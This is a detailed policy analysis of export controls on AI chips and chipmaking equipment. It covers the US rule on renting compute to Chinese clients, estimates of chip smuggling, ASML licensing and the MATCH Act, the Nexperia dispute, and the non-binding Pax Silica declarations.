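If a data centre buys chips to serve European clients and later rents more than the permitted amount to a Chinese client, US law treats the change of use as a transfer, and the owner or operator needs a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that this requirement applies even to someone who had no part in the original purchase, and that the usual exemption for foreign goods with a small American component does not apply.

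Operators that served such customers above the limit before publication have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". The rule is already in force, though BIS is accepting comments until 19 January. Recommendation systems like those used by shops and social networks are exempt, which probably benefits TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

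A separate part of the rule requires licences for all exports of AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Amazon can therefore expand in Malaysia if the reports are filed, while a Malaysian cloud company has to wait for a licence. The Diffusion Rule would have had the same effect in central Europe on a larger scale. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, and governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the American control system.

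No EU country is on that list, so a European operator can keep buying chips, but it has to know more about its customers. BIS expects data centres to carry out "robust due diligence", including on direct and indirect ownership, and a customer's address in Munich or Stockholm doesn't establish who its ultimate parent is. Volvo Cars, for example, is a Swedish company, but its majority owner is Geely of Hangzhou. As the rule is worded, a Swedish data centre that rented Volvo 800 H100s to train driving software would need a US licence. BIS might well grant it, but the operator would still have to ask a foreign government for permission to sell computing time to a local carmaker, and it could lose its next chip delivery if it didn't.

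It is unclear how BIS will treat earlier contracts. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule includes "significant but contestable assertions" about whether past rentals to Chinese-owned companies were legal. Operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions have good grounds to dispute those assertions, though few will want to sue the agency that controls their supply.

Chinese companies reacted within days. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the training of the company's next models. Alibaba, which has data centres in Frankfurt, London and Asia, warned the next day that the rule could affect some of its plans to expand abroad and said it was still working out the consequences. Its capital spending in the latest quarter was 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion), up 60% from a year earlier. The Chinese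 government called the rule economic coercion.

### How many chips get through?

Smuggling is the older way around the controls, and estimates of its size differ by a factor of hundreds depending on the method.

The largest estimate comes from comparing customs statistics. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The method makes sense because smugglers have to deceive Malaysian officials but have less to fear from Chinese ones, who do not enforce American law. If a chip and its share of the server cost around $35,000, the $3.2 billion difference would be about 90,000 chips.

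The gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of the server trade is a good reason for suspicion, but it can't give an exact count of restricted chips reaching China. Two countries' trade statistics rarely match, even for ordinary goods. China generally records imports by country of origin, so a Malaysian server shipped through Hong Kong can appear in China's data as an import from Malaysia and in Malaysia's data as an export to Hong Kong. Some of the servers may also contain no restricted chips.

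*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the American non-profit C4ADS, looked for individual transactions. It found from Chinese government records that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of much larger contracts with suppliers that had no evident credentials, and most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. In trade records from Southeast Asia, the study found 50 shipments to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia from 2023 to 2025, worth about $13.4 million.

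That is less than half a percent of the gap Juniewicz found. Kondi is probably right that the true volume is far higher, since the study counts only chips named in public documents, and careful smugglers avoid naming them there. The documented sales still confirm that small purchases by institutions close to the Chinese military are hard to stop.

*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four federal cases since 2025 in which shell companies and false paperwork were used to move Nvidia chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in one of these cases after exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Prosecutors alleged that others in the scheme had Nvidia's labels replaced with those of an invented brand. In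 a larger case in March 2026, prosecutors charged three people linked to the American server maker Super Micro over $2.5 billion of servers sold to a company in Southeast Asia. They alleged that many of the servers went on to China and that dummies took their place when inspectors came.

The most important investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. It imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, more than any other company in Southeast Asia, according to press reports that Kondi cites. US officials suspect it of passing chips on to China. No court has found that it did, and renting a Chinese developer chips that stayed in Malaysia may not have broken any rule at the time.

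The case also shows that enforcement can be slow. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but the department did not add the company and six others from Southeast Asia to the Entity List until 23 November 2026 (Rhodium Group, *Recursive Self-Denial*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly complained that Commerce had been late. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to protect relations with China. If so, the delay was due more to policy than to a lack of evidence or investigators.

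BIS is also short of investigators. Its entire 2025 budget, which covered every kind of controlled product, was about $191 million, and it had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. One person cannot check which chips are in Malaysia's data centres, so BIS depends on local authorities. Malaysia has required permits for shipments of American AI chips since 2025. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that Malaysian officials stopped servers that were declared as electrical components and bound for another Asian country. That shipment was worth almost as much as all 50 shipments in Kondi's trade records combined.

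### Chips that report where they are

Some members of Congress want technology to do what inspectors cannot. Bills in the Senate would have the Commerce Department track AI chips after export. The usual proposal relies on the fact that signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key built into the hardware, and the server measures how long the answer takes:

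maximum distance = (response time × 200,000 km/s) ÷ 2

Suppose a company says its chips are in Johor, just across the water from Singapore. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it cannot be more than 400 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is in or near Johor. Networks are often congested, so a slow reply is weaker evidence that the chip has been moved, and inspectors would have to follow it up. The scheme also fails if someone can copy the secret key out of the chip and leave a cheap computer in Johor to reply in its place.

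Nvidia has developed software of this kind, which customers can choose to install. It resists compulsory tracking, which could hurt its sales. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied building any. European buyers might also dislike a chip that sends regular reports to an American company or agency.

Location checks would have made smuggling much harder in the Texas case and could have exposed the dummy servers that prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case. But they can't stop Chinese developers from renting chips abroad, because a Blackwell in Johor that runs all day for a developer in Hangzhou is still where its owner says it is. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers have found traces of these chips in Chinese models. Such traces could show what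 hardware a developer used, but not whether it smuggled the chips or rented them legally.

### The effect on China's computing power and its models

The controls have left Chinese companies with less computing power than they would like. Lau's remarks are good evidence of this, even though an executive with delayed products may be glad to blame Washington. But the controls also leaked badly. Rhodium Group, a research firm, has modelled how much the leaks matter by comparing the computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese companies. The American total in 2027 would be six times the Chinese total under looser enforcement, and twelve times if Washington stopped smuggling and remote access and withdrew the H200 licences.

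Doubling the ratio halves China's share. Rhodium's model therefore implies that about half of the computing power Chinese companies would otherwise have in 2027 depends on foreign chips that the United States could still deny them. This is roughly consistent with the Institute for Progress's estimate that renting alone would provide a third. Smuggling and licensed sales would then provide the remaining sixth or so, which would make renting the largest gap in the controls. Both estimates come from models with uncertain inputs, and nobody has measured either quantity.

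The outlook for 2030 depends on Chinese factories as well as US policy. In the table's "more trade" scenario, President Trump lets Chinese companies rent computing power through the big American cloud providers.

| US policy | Ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows slowly | Ratio in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| More trade | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

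Strict enforcement widens the gap in every case, but a successful Chinese chip industry would undo most of the gain within three years. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of the two policies, because fear of Chinese retaliation and changing influence in the White House will keep Washington from committing to either.

The effect on the quality of Chinese models is much harder to establish. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says they could be up to nine months behind American models as restrictions tighten, somewhat more than the lag in Epoch AI's cyber tests. Critics of the controls cite lags like these to argue that a half-year delay is too small a result for four years of restrictions, while supporters cite them to argue that there might be no delay at all without the controls.

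Good Chinese models do not show that chips are unimportant, because developers trained some of them on chips that the controls were supposed to deny them. These models may only show that the controls had gaps. Developers also narrow the gap with leading models in other ways, such as more efficient training methods and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A company short of chips may also use most of them for one excellent model and then be unable to serve many customers with it. The shortage would then appear in market share and prices before it appeared in test scores.

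Even that sign is unreliable for open-weight models, because other companies can run them. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American infrastructure is helping Chinese models spread around the world. The November rule probably won't change this. If a European cloud company runs Kimi for a European customer, it supplies computing power to a European company, and the model's nationality does not matter.

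A better test will come after the 17 February 2027 deadline. If operators comply, developers that relied on rented Blackwells will have to train their next models on fewer or weaker chips, and those models should start to appear later that year. If those developers clearly slowed down, and companies that already used domestic chips slowed down less, that would be the best evidence so far that access to computing power decides model quality. If both groups kept pace, the case for the controls would be much weaker.

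How much a slowdown in 2027 would be worth again depends on timing. Rhodium traces the disagreement to the prospect of AI that can build its own successors. Anthropic and many advocates of strict controls expect such AI soon, which makes the ratio of twelve in 2027 matter most. Jensen Huang and other opponents of tighter controls see self-improvement as one more step in a gradual process. Their view gives more weight to the 2030 figures, which Washington has less control over.

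## What do the Netherlands, Japan and the EU control themselves?

Japan's trade ministry licenses exports of chipmaking machines made by Nikon and Tokyo Electron, and the Dutch government licenses exports of those made by ASML. Both governments have required licences for more of these machines since 2023, largely because the US government asked them to. The US Congress is considering a bill, the MATCH Act, that would put the machines under American rules unless the two governments adopt equivalent rules.

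### One European list and several national ones

A company in the EU needs a licence to export anything in Annex I of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), the common list of dual-use goods. Some unlisted goods also need a licence because of their intended use, such as in weapons of mass destruction or for military purposes in countries under an arms embargo, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *Dual-use export controls*. These end-use rules fit chipmaking machines poorly, because a factory can make phone processors and military ones on the same equipment.

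Article 9 lets a member state require licences for further goods to protect public security or human rights. Its list applies only to exports from that state, but under Article 10 other members can rely on it once the European Commission has published it. Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2021) calls such controls "transmissible", though they do not spread automatically. For example, a dealer in Dresden can sell a second-hand ASML machine to a Chinese factory without a licence if the model is on the Dutch list but not on the German or the common EU list. The German authorities can require a licence by giving notice that the machine may serve a purpose that endangers public security or human rights, but only if they hear of the sale in time.

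The Commission published the first collection of national lists in October 2023. It consisted of a Dutch and a Spanish list, which covered some chipmaking equipment, according to VATupdate's *The European Commission publishes a summary of national control lists* (2023). According to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*, France, Germany, Italy, Finland and Sweden have since written their own lists, and the lists can differ in wording and coverage. In Belgium, Flanders and Wallonia have separate decrees (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), so the Flemish government is responsible for exports from imec in Leuven, one of the world's leading chip research centres.

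Member states started writing their own control lists because the EU's main source of new entries was blocked. The EU used to copy most of its list from international agreements, above all the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states decide by consensus which dual-use goods to control. Russia is a member and has blocked updates since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Older entries stayed in force, but members could not add newer chip tools or quantum computers.

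The Commission found a way around the Russian veto in 2025. Article 17 of the regulation allows it to amend the common list "in conformity with the relevant obligations and commitments", and a Commission white paper had suggested using this power for the blocked items, as Mondaq's *EU updates dual-use export control list* recounts. The member states had endorsed these items, although an exporter could argue that a proposal Russia vetoed never became a commitment. University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* notes that the Parliament and the Council had two months to object before the new list appeared in November. The list includes quantum computers and some chipmaking machines. The Commission can now add items without Russia's consent, but two national authorities can still reach different decisions about the same machine.

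### Why one ASML machine needed a licence and another did not

A lithography machine can print finer patterns with light of a shorter wavelength. The common list estimates how fine with this formula:

smallest feature = wavelength × 0.35 ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the machine focuses. ASML's best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use laser light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. These immersion machines score 50 nanometres. In an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machine, a laser turns droplets of tin into plasma that gives off light at 13.5 nanometres. Glass would absorb this light, so the machine focuses it with mirrors. With an aperture of 0.33, the machine scores 14 nanometres.

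The list covered machines that use light below 193 nanometres or have a calculated resolution of 45 nanometres or less. EUV machines met both conditions, while immersion DUV machines narrowly missed both. The Dutch government therefore needed no new law in 2019 when, under pressure from the first Trump administration, it held back ASML's licence to export EUV machines to China. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, but it could sell immersion machines freely in China until 2023.

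The formula understates what immersion machines can do. In practice they print lines about 38 nanometres wide, and a factory can make much finer patterns by printing several times and interleaving the results. The Chinese foundry SMIC made a 7-nanometre processor for a Huawei phone this way in 2023. The method takes more steps and spoils more chips than EUV would. Each pass must also line up with the previous one to within a nanometre or two, an accuracy that engineers call overlay. When governments started to control immersion machines, they used overlay to tell the models apart.

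### Licences since 2023

The American controls of October 2022 stopped Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from supplying advanced Chinese factories, while their Dutch and Japanese competitors could still supply them. After months of American lobbying, the American, Dutch and Japanese governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but never published its text.

Japan's rules took effect on 23 July 2023. They require licences to export 23 types of equipment, including immersion lithography machines and tools for coating, etching and cleaning wafers. Exports to 42 friendly countries go through a simpler procedure. The Dutch rules followed on 1 September and cover immersion machines with an overlay of 1.5 nanometres or less, which meant ASML's NXT:2000i and later models. Neither government named China in its rules.

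Two older ASML models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, remained outside the Dutch rules. In October 2023 BIS claimed jurisdiction over them if they contained any American parts and were going to an advanced Chinese factory. ASML then needed American but not Dutch permission for these shipments until September 2024, when the Dutch government began requiring its own licence for both models. In April 2025 it extended its controls to some measuring and inspection machines.

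ASML's annual results show how much it sold to China in these years:

| Year | China's share of ASML's machine sales | New Dutch licence requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14% | none |
| 2023 | 29% | newest immersion machines |
| 2024 | 41% | NXT:1970i and 1980i |
| 2025 | 33% | some measuring and inspection machines |

The share nearly tripled while the controls were tightening, partly because customers elsewhere postponed deliveries, which freed machines for Chinese buyers who had been waiting. Chinese factories also had good reason to stock up, since months passed between the first reports of each control and the day it took effect. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) puts China at about a fifth of ASML's revenue, which includes servicing as well as machines.

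### The machines already in China

After the purchases of those years, Chinese factories had hundreds of immersion machines, according to the *MATCH Act Primer* (2026) from the Vandenberg Coalition, an American policy group. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep staff at the factories to calibrate equipment and replace parts. American law bars American toolmakers from doing this at advanced Chinese factories, but the Netherlands and Japan still allow their companies to do it, even for machines they can no longer sell there.

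Some experts told ChinaTalk that the machines would stop working within a year if servicing ended. ChinaTalk itself is sceptical, because most of the field engineers are Chinese and the factories could hire them directly at higher pay. Parts would be harder to replace than engineers. The laser in an immersion machine wears out, and new ones come mainly from Cymer, a Californian company that ASML owns, and Gigaphoton of Japan. A Beijing company, RSLaser, might be able to supply replacements, but China has no substitute for the whole machine. Factories would most likely lose output gradually as they used up spare parts, and would dismantle some machines to repair others.

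A ban on servicing also has a drawback for the controls, because the Dutch and US governments would lose their best source of information on the machines. An engineer who visits a machine every week knows where it is and roughly how hard the factory is using it.

### The MATCH Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, would set allied governments a deadline. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced it on 2 April, and a Senate version followed. The House text would work as follows:

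1. As soon as the law took effect, American officials would ask the governments of equipment-making countries to refuse all exports of key machines to China. Factories in China that already exist and belong to foreign companies, such as Samsung's in Xi'an, would be exempt.
2. They would also ask for a ban on supplying or servicing China's advanced factories and any plant of certain Chinese companies, among them SMIC and Huawei.
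3. After 150 days, the officials would have to certify to Congress that the allies had complied or else impose the same controls under American law. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days.
4. If an ally complied later, Washington could lift its own controls on that country's exports, but it would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its rules.

The bill covers every immersion machine "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics", which would remove the distinction on which the Dutch controls rest. It would also claim jurisdiction over machines with any share of controlled American parts, instead of the usual 25%, or with a single chip that presumably came from a factory with American equipment. Officials could also restrict American components, which would be the simpler way to put pressure on ASML because Cymer makes ASML's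 light sources in San Diego.

The House text expires after five years, which weakens ChinaTalk's argument that the law would constrain future presidents almost permanently. The law's supporters have a better argument, based on fairness. Washington asked American companies to give up servicing revenue on the assumption that the allies would follow, and after several years the allies still have not.

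The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). The act's best chance of becoming law is as part of the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of that bill on 8 December. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the text includes the MATCH Act, along with two bills on chip sales to China and chip smuggling, and that both chambers still have to vote on the defence bill. Shortly before the release, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego called the MATCH Act too broad and said it might have to wait until 2027. Any version Congress passes may therefore differ from the April text.

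The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, left for Washington on 9 December to argue against the MATCH Act. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the act "extremely ill-advised" and unnecessary, given the agreements already in place (ABC News, *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban*, 2026). The Dutch parliament has also written to Congress, warning that the bill could damage the technological lead it is supposed to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, says allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation.

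ASML would lose revenue under the MATCH Act, but perhaps not much. Morningstar, an investment research firm, estimated that the act threatened €5 billion to €7 billion of sales in China. That is 15% to 21% of ASML's 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion, though Morningstar expected the company to redirect most of those sales to other customers. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives a higher figure, up to $9 billion. As long as factories elsewhere are short of machines, the Dutch government's loss of authority would be more serious than ASML's loss of revenue. The government could avoid direct American control by copying the American rules within 150 days, but it would then have no say over those rules.

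### Nexperia

Nexperia, a company in Nijmegen, makes diodes and transistors that mostly cost a few cents each. They have little to do with AI, but a modern car contains hundreds of them. Nexperia makes many of its wafers in Hamburg and Manchester. Before the dispute, about 70% of its shipments came from a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, that cuts the wafers and packages the chips, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. Nexperia is owned by Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company that BIS put on the Entity List in December 2024.

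At first the listing did not affect Nexperia, because the Entity List applied only to the organisations it named. In late September 2025 BIS extended it to any company in which listed organisations together hold at least 50%. This meant suppliers would need an American licence to sell controlled equipment or software to Nexperia. Dutch court papers show that American officials had told the Dutch government in June that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, to get an exemption.

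On 30 September the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. It let him block or reverse decisions by Nexperia's management. Days later an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang at the request of other executives and put Wingtech's shares under a trustee. Karremans denied acting on American instructions and said that Zhang had been moving technology and production out of Europe. Given the timing, the American rule very likely played some part, but the executives who went to court also had their own complaints about how Zhang ran the company.

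China's commerce ministry responded on 4 October by banning exports by Nexperia's Chinese plant and its subcontractors. Carmakers had only a few weeks of stock, and parts from a new supplier need months of testing before they can go into a car. Volkswagen warned of possible stoppages, the German parts maker Bosch cut working hours at its plant in Salzgitter, and Honda halted a factory in Mexico. Most European assembly lines kept running because the ban was short. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce on 30 October, under which Washington suspended the affiliates rule for a year and Beijing allowed exports of Nexperia's chips for civilian use to resume. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November.

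Nexperia itself has not recovered. In late October 2025 its Dutch headquarters stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, saying the Chinese side had not paid for them. The Chinese operation then found other suppliers. Zhang (2026), in *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban*, reports for the state newspaper China Daily that the operation reached mass production on larger wafers in less than 11 months. One of its own executives made that claim at a product launch, but Nexperia's lawyers also describe a working competitor. Li (2026), in *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, writes that the lawyers are seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three others for setting it up.

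On 11 November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech says the order has no force in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the court's appointees are looking for buyers for a minority or majority stake in Nexperia.

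A majority sale would also solve Nexperia's problem with American law, because Wingtech's holding would fall below 50%. That problem could return soon, as the one-year suspension of the affiliates rule was due to end on 9 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it only until 10 January 2027. Beijing also renewed its suspension of export bans on 16 American organisations for two months, as Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports. Chinese exporters still have to apply for a licence to supply them. The matching periods suggest that each government is keeping its restrictions ready in case the talks fail.

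### What Europe can withhold and what it can lose

Only ASML can make EUV machines, while several companies make transistors like Nexperia's. Yet China's export ban on these cheap parts hurt European industry within weeks, while Chinese factories have operated under the Dutch controls for three years. Carmakers cannot finish a car without transistors, but a chip factory that is refused a new lithography machine can keep using its old ones. Europe's position is therefore stronger in a long dispute than in a short one, but a government under pressure from carmakers may not be able to hold out that long.

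These decisions can also harm countries that had no part in them. The Dutch government acted alone against Nexperia, and German factories bore much of the risk. The same may have happened in July 2023, when China announced controls on gallium and germanium three days after the Dutch government published its rules on immersion lithography machines. China did not call this retaliation, and was probably responding at least as much to the United States, but the controls applied to buyers in every EU country. This is a good argument for making such decisions at EU level, but the Dutch have an equally good reason to resist, since 26 other governments would then have a say over ASML, their most valuable company.

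ASML gives the Netherlands less leverage over Washington than its monopoly suggests. The Dutch could in theory refuse to supply American chipmakers, but this would deprive ASML of some of its best customers and hurt the supply of AI chips, on which Europe also depends. The Elcano Royal Institute argues that Europe's division into 27 industrial policies further weakens its bargaining position, and that the United States prefers to deal with the Netherlands separately, for example as a member of Pax Silica.

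European governments once defeated an American export ban of this kind. In 1982 President Reagan banned American companies and their European subsidiaries from working on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments ordered the companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the ban within months. ChinaTalk doubts that the MATCH Act would cause a comparable quarrel, because the pipeline affected whole countries' energy supply, while servicing Chinese factories matters to a few companies. The Dutch government could still order ASML to honour its service contracts in China, but the United States could then stop shipments of light sources from San Diego.

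## What do the AI supply-chain pacts commit their signatories to?

The Pax Silica Declaration, which founded the American-led initiative of that name on AI supply chains, places no obligations on its signatories. It therefore did not settle the dispute over ASML when the Dutch government signed it in June 2026, while Congress was considering whether to put the company's machines under American rules. The initiative's two later texts, the AI Opportunity Statement of June 2026 and the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026, create no legal duties either. The EU made more specific promises to Washington in a trade statement of August 2025, including one to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips, but no court can enforce them.

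### The wording of the Pax Silica Declaration

The *Pax Silica Declaration* has fewer than 500 words. Its verbs show how little each signatory takes on:

| The signatories... | Subject |
|---|---|
| "affirm" | a shared commitment to prosperity, technological progress and economic security |
| "recognize" | that they need reliable supply chains and trustworthy AI systems |
| "encourage" | partnerships on software, AI models, networks, chips, manufacturing, transport, minerals and energy |
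| "support" | a shared ecosystem of trusted AI developers and vendors |
| "will endeavor" | to give trusted partners access to the "full stack" of AI technology |
| "understand the importance of" | acting against non-market practices and cooperating to enforce their own technology controls |
| "intend" | to cooperate more closely on economic and national security |
| "seek" | to build trusted cables, data centres and other information networks |

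The Pax Silica declaration does not contain the words "shall" or "agree", which governments use to bind themselves and which the State Department advises its officials to avoid in non-binding texts. It has no deadlines, budget or secretariat, and no procedure for settling disputes or expelling a member. A government could sign it and do nothing without being in breach. Tao (2026), in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a Euronews report that the European Commission confirmed the declaration is non-binding and called it a political statement.

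The clause on access comes closest to a promise, but a country that Washington had refused chips could not easily rely on it. The text does not define a trusted partner, and a government that refuses a licence can always say that it endeavoured to provide access. An early test came in June 2026, the month of the initiative's second summit, when the US Commerce Department forced the American developer Anthropic to disable its newest models for all foreign nationals, including citizens of every other signatory. In The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, a State Department representative said that American dominance and the protection of critical technologies were "not mutually exclusive", and that Pax Silica rested on that understanding. So Washington apparently considers the access clause compatible with cutting its partners off when it sees a security risk.

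The passage on "non-market practices" is about China, though the declaration never names it. The phrase usually means state subsidies and other government support that let companies sell below cost. The declaration mentions overcapacity and dumping, and the signatories intend to take "complementary actions as appropriate". This wording lets each government decide what action to take, if any. If Chinese factories flooded the market with cheap chips, for example, the United States could impose tariffs and the EU could open an anti-dumping investigation.

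On export controls, the signatories only acknowledge that it is important to cooperate in enforcing "our respective policies" against "undue access, influence, or control". The word "respective" means that the clause refers to each country's own rules, and it does not require any signatory to change them. The Dutch government can cite the clause to show that it is doing its part by enforcing the Dutch licensing rules, which let ASML service machines in advanced Chinese factories, and American officials can cite it when they ask the Dutch to stop the servicing.

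The call for "reducing excessive dependencies" is also open to interpretation. American officials mainly mean dependence on Chinese minerals and factories, but a European government could apply the phrase to American cloud companies. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) comes close to this reading when it says that international cooperation will contribute to the EU's technological sovereignty.

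### Who has signed

| Date | New signatories | European signatories |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | United States, United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel | United Kingdom |
| January 2026 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates | none |
| February 2026 | India | none |
| March to June 2026 | Sweden, Finland, Norway, Philippines | Sweden, Finland, Norway |
| Second summit, late June 2026 | EU, Germany, Greece, Netherlands, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan, Panama | EU, Germany, Greece, Netherlands |

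The December row follows ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from an American technology think tank. BowerGroupAsia's *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies* says that Israel, like the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates, attended the first summit without signing. Greece may have joined earlier than the table shows, since GovConExec already included it among a dozen members when Sweden signed. The table lists 23 names, while Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs the initiative, gave a total of 24 in June, and ITIF counted 25 by August. The uncertainty about membership affects nobody's rights, though it would be a serious problem in a treaty.

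Taiwan's factories make almost every leading AI chip, but Taiwan attended the first summit only as an observer, and none of the participating governments recognises it as a state. *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, a paper by Bean for the think tank ORF America, counts Taiwan and the EU as participants in addition to 24 countries.

Five EU members in the table signed for themselves as well as through the EU. The national signatures matter more for export controls, because national authorities decide on licences. For most other members, including France, one of the declaration's sharpest critics, only the EU's signature applies. That signature still required some agreement among governments, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that the Commission needs approval from the Council, where the member states sit, before signing even a non-binding text of this sort with a foreign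 country. The court reasoned that a non-binding text can still set policy.

### The AI Opportunity Statement

The second Pax Silica summit, held in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, also produced a text about regulation, the AI Opportunity Statement. ITIF counts 35 signatories of the statement and 25 of the declaration, so at least ten signed the statement without joining the declaration. Bahrain was apparently one of them, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*.

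The signatories favour a "pro-growth, pro-innovation" approach to AI and want to empower "builders, startups, developers, and the private sector", according to the text quoted in Benzinga's *US, Allies Move To Strengthen AI Supply Chains* (2026). MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the declaration as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Helberg said at the summit that governments should look at AI mainly "through the lens of opportunity" rather than restriction.

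The statement takes a position on domestic law, which the original declaration mostly avoided. But a government with strict rules can easily call them pro-innovation, as the Commission does with the EU's AI Act. The statement is more likely to affect arguments about future laws. If a signatory proposes a new duty for AI developers, American diplomats and companies can point out that the signatory has endorsed growth over restriction.

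In early July an EU delegation was in the United States to settle the scope of a regular technology dialogue, which would cover frontier AI models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity. A Commission spokesperson said that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation" (Axios, *Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026).

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. All ten had joined Pax Silica by February, and none belongs to the EU. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission were expected to sign later that week, according to 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese article based on Financial Times reporting. It is unclear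 whether they did. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that EU governments had objected beforehand to vague definitions and possible limits on their freedom to regulate.

The new text goes further than the first declaration by specifying what the signatories want to protect. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) gives the new text's two definitions, which both use "Super Intelligence", Washington's new official term for AI.

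- *Sensitive technologies* are goods, software, materials, knowledge, components and manufacturing capabilities that AI supply chains need. They qualify if theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by a hostile actor could bring a significant military or intelligence advantage, give someone undue economic leverage or endanger national or economic security.
- *Critical infrastructure* means the physical and digital systems that support those supply chains and essential services, such as ports, transport, communications, energy networks and digital platforms. It qualifies if disruption, hostile control or exposure of its data could do significant harm.

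Applying these definitions takes judgment, whereas an engineer can work out from a data sheet whether a chip exceeds the export control threshold of 4,800 for total processing performance. An ASML lithography machine surely creates "undue economic leverage", and gallium probably does. After China's export ban of October 2025, someone could even argue that Nexperia's cheap transistors do, since servers need such parts in their power supplies.

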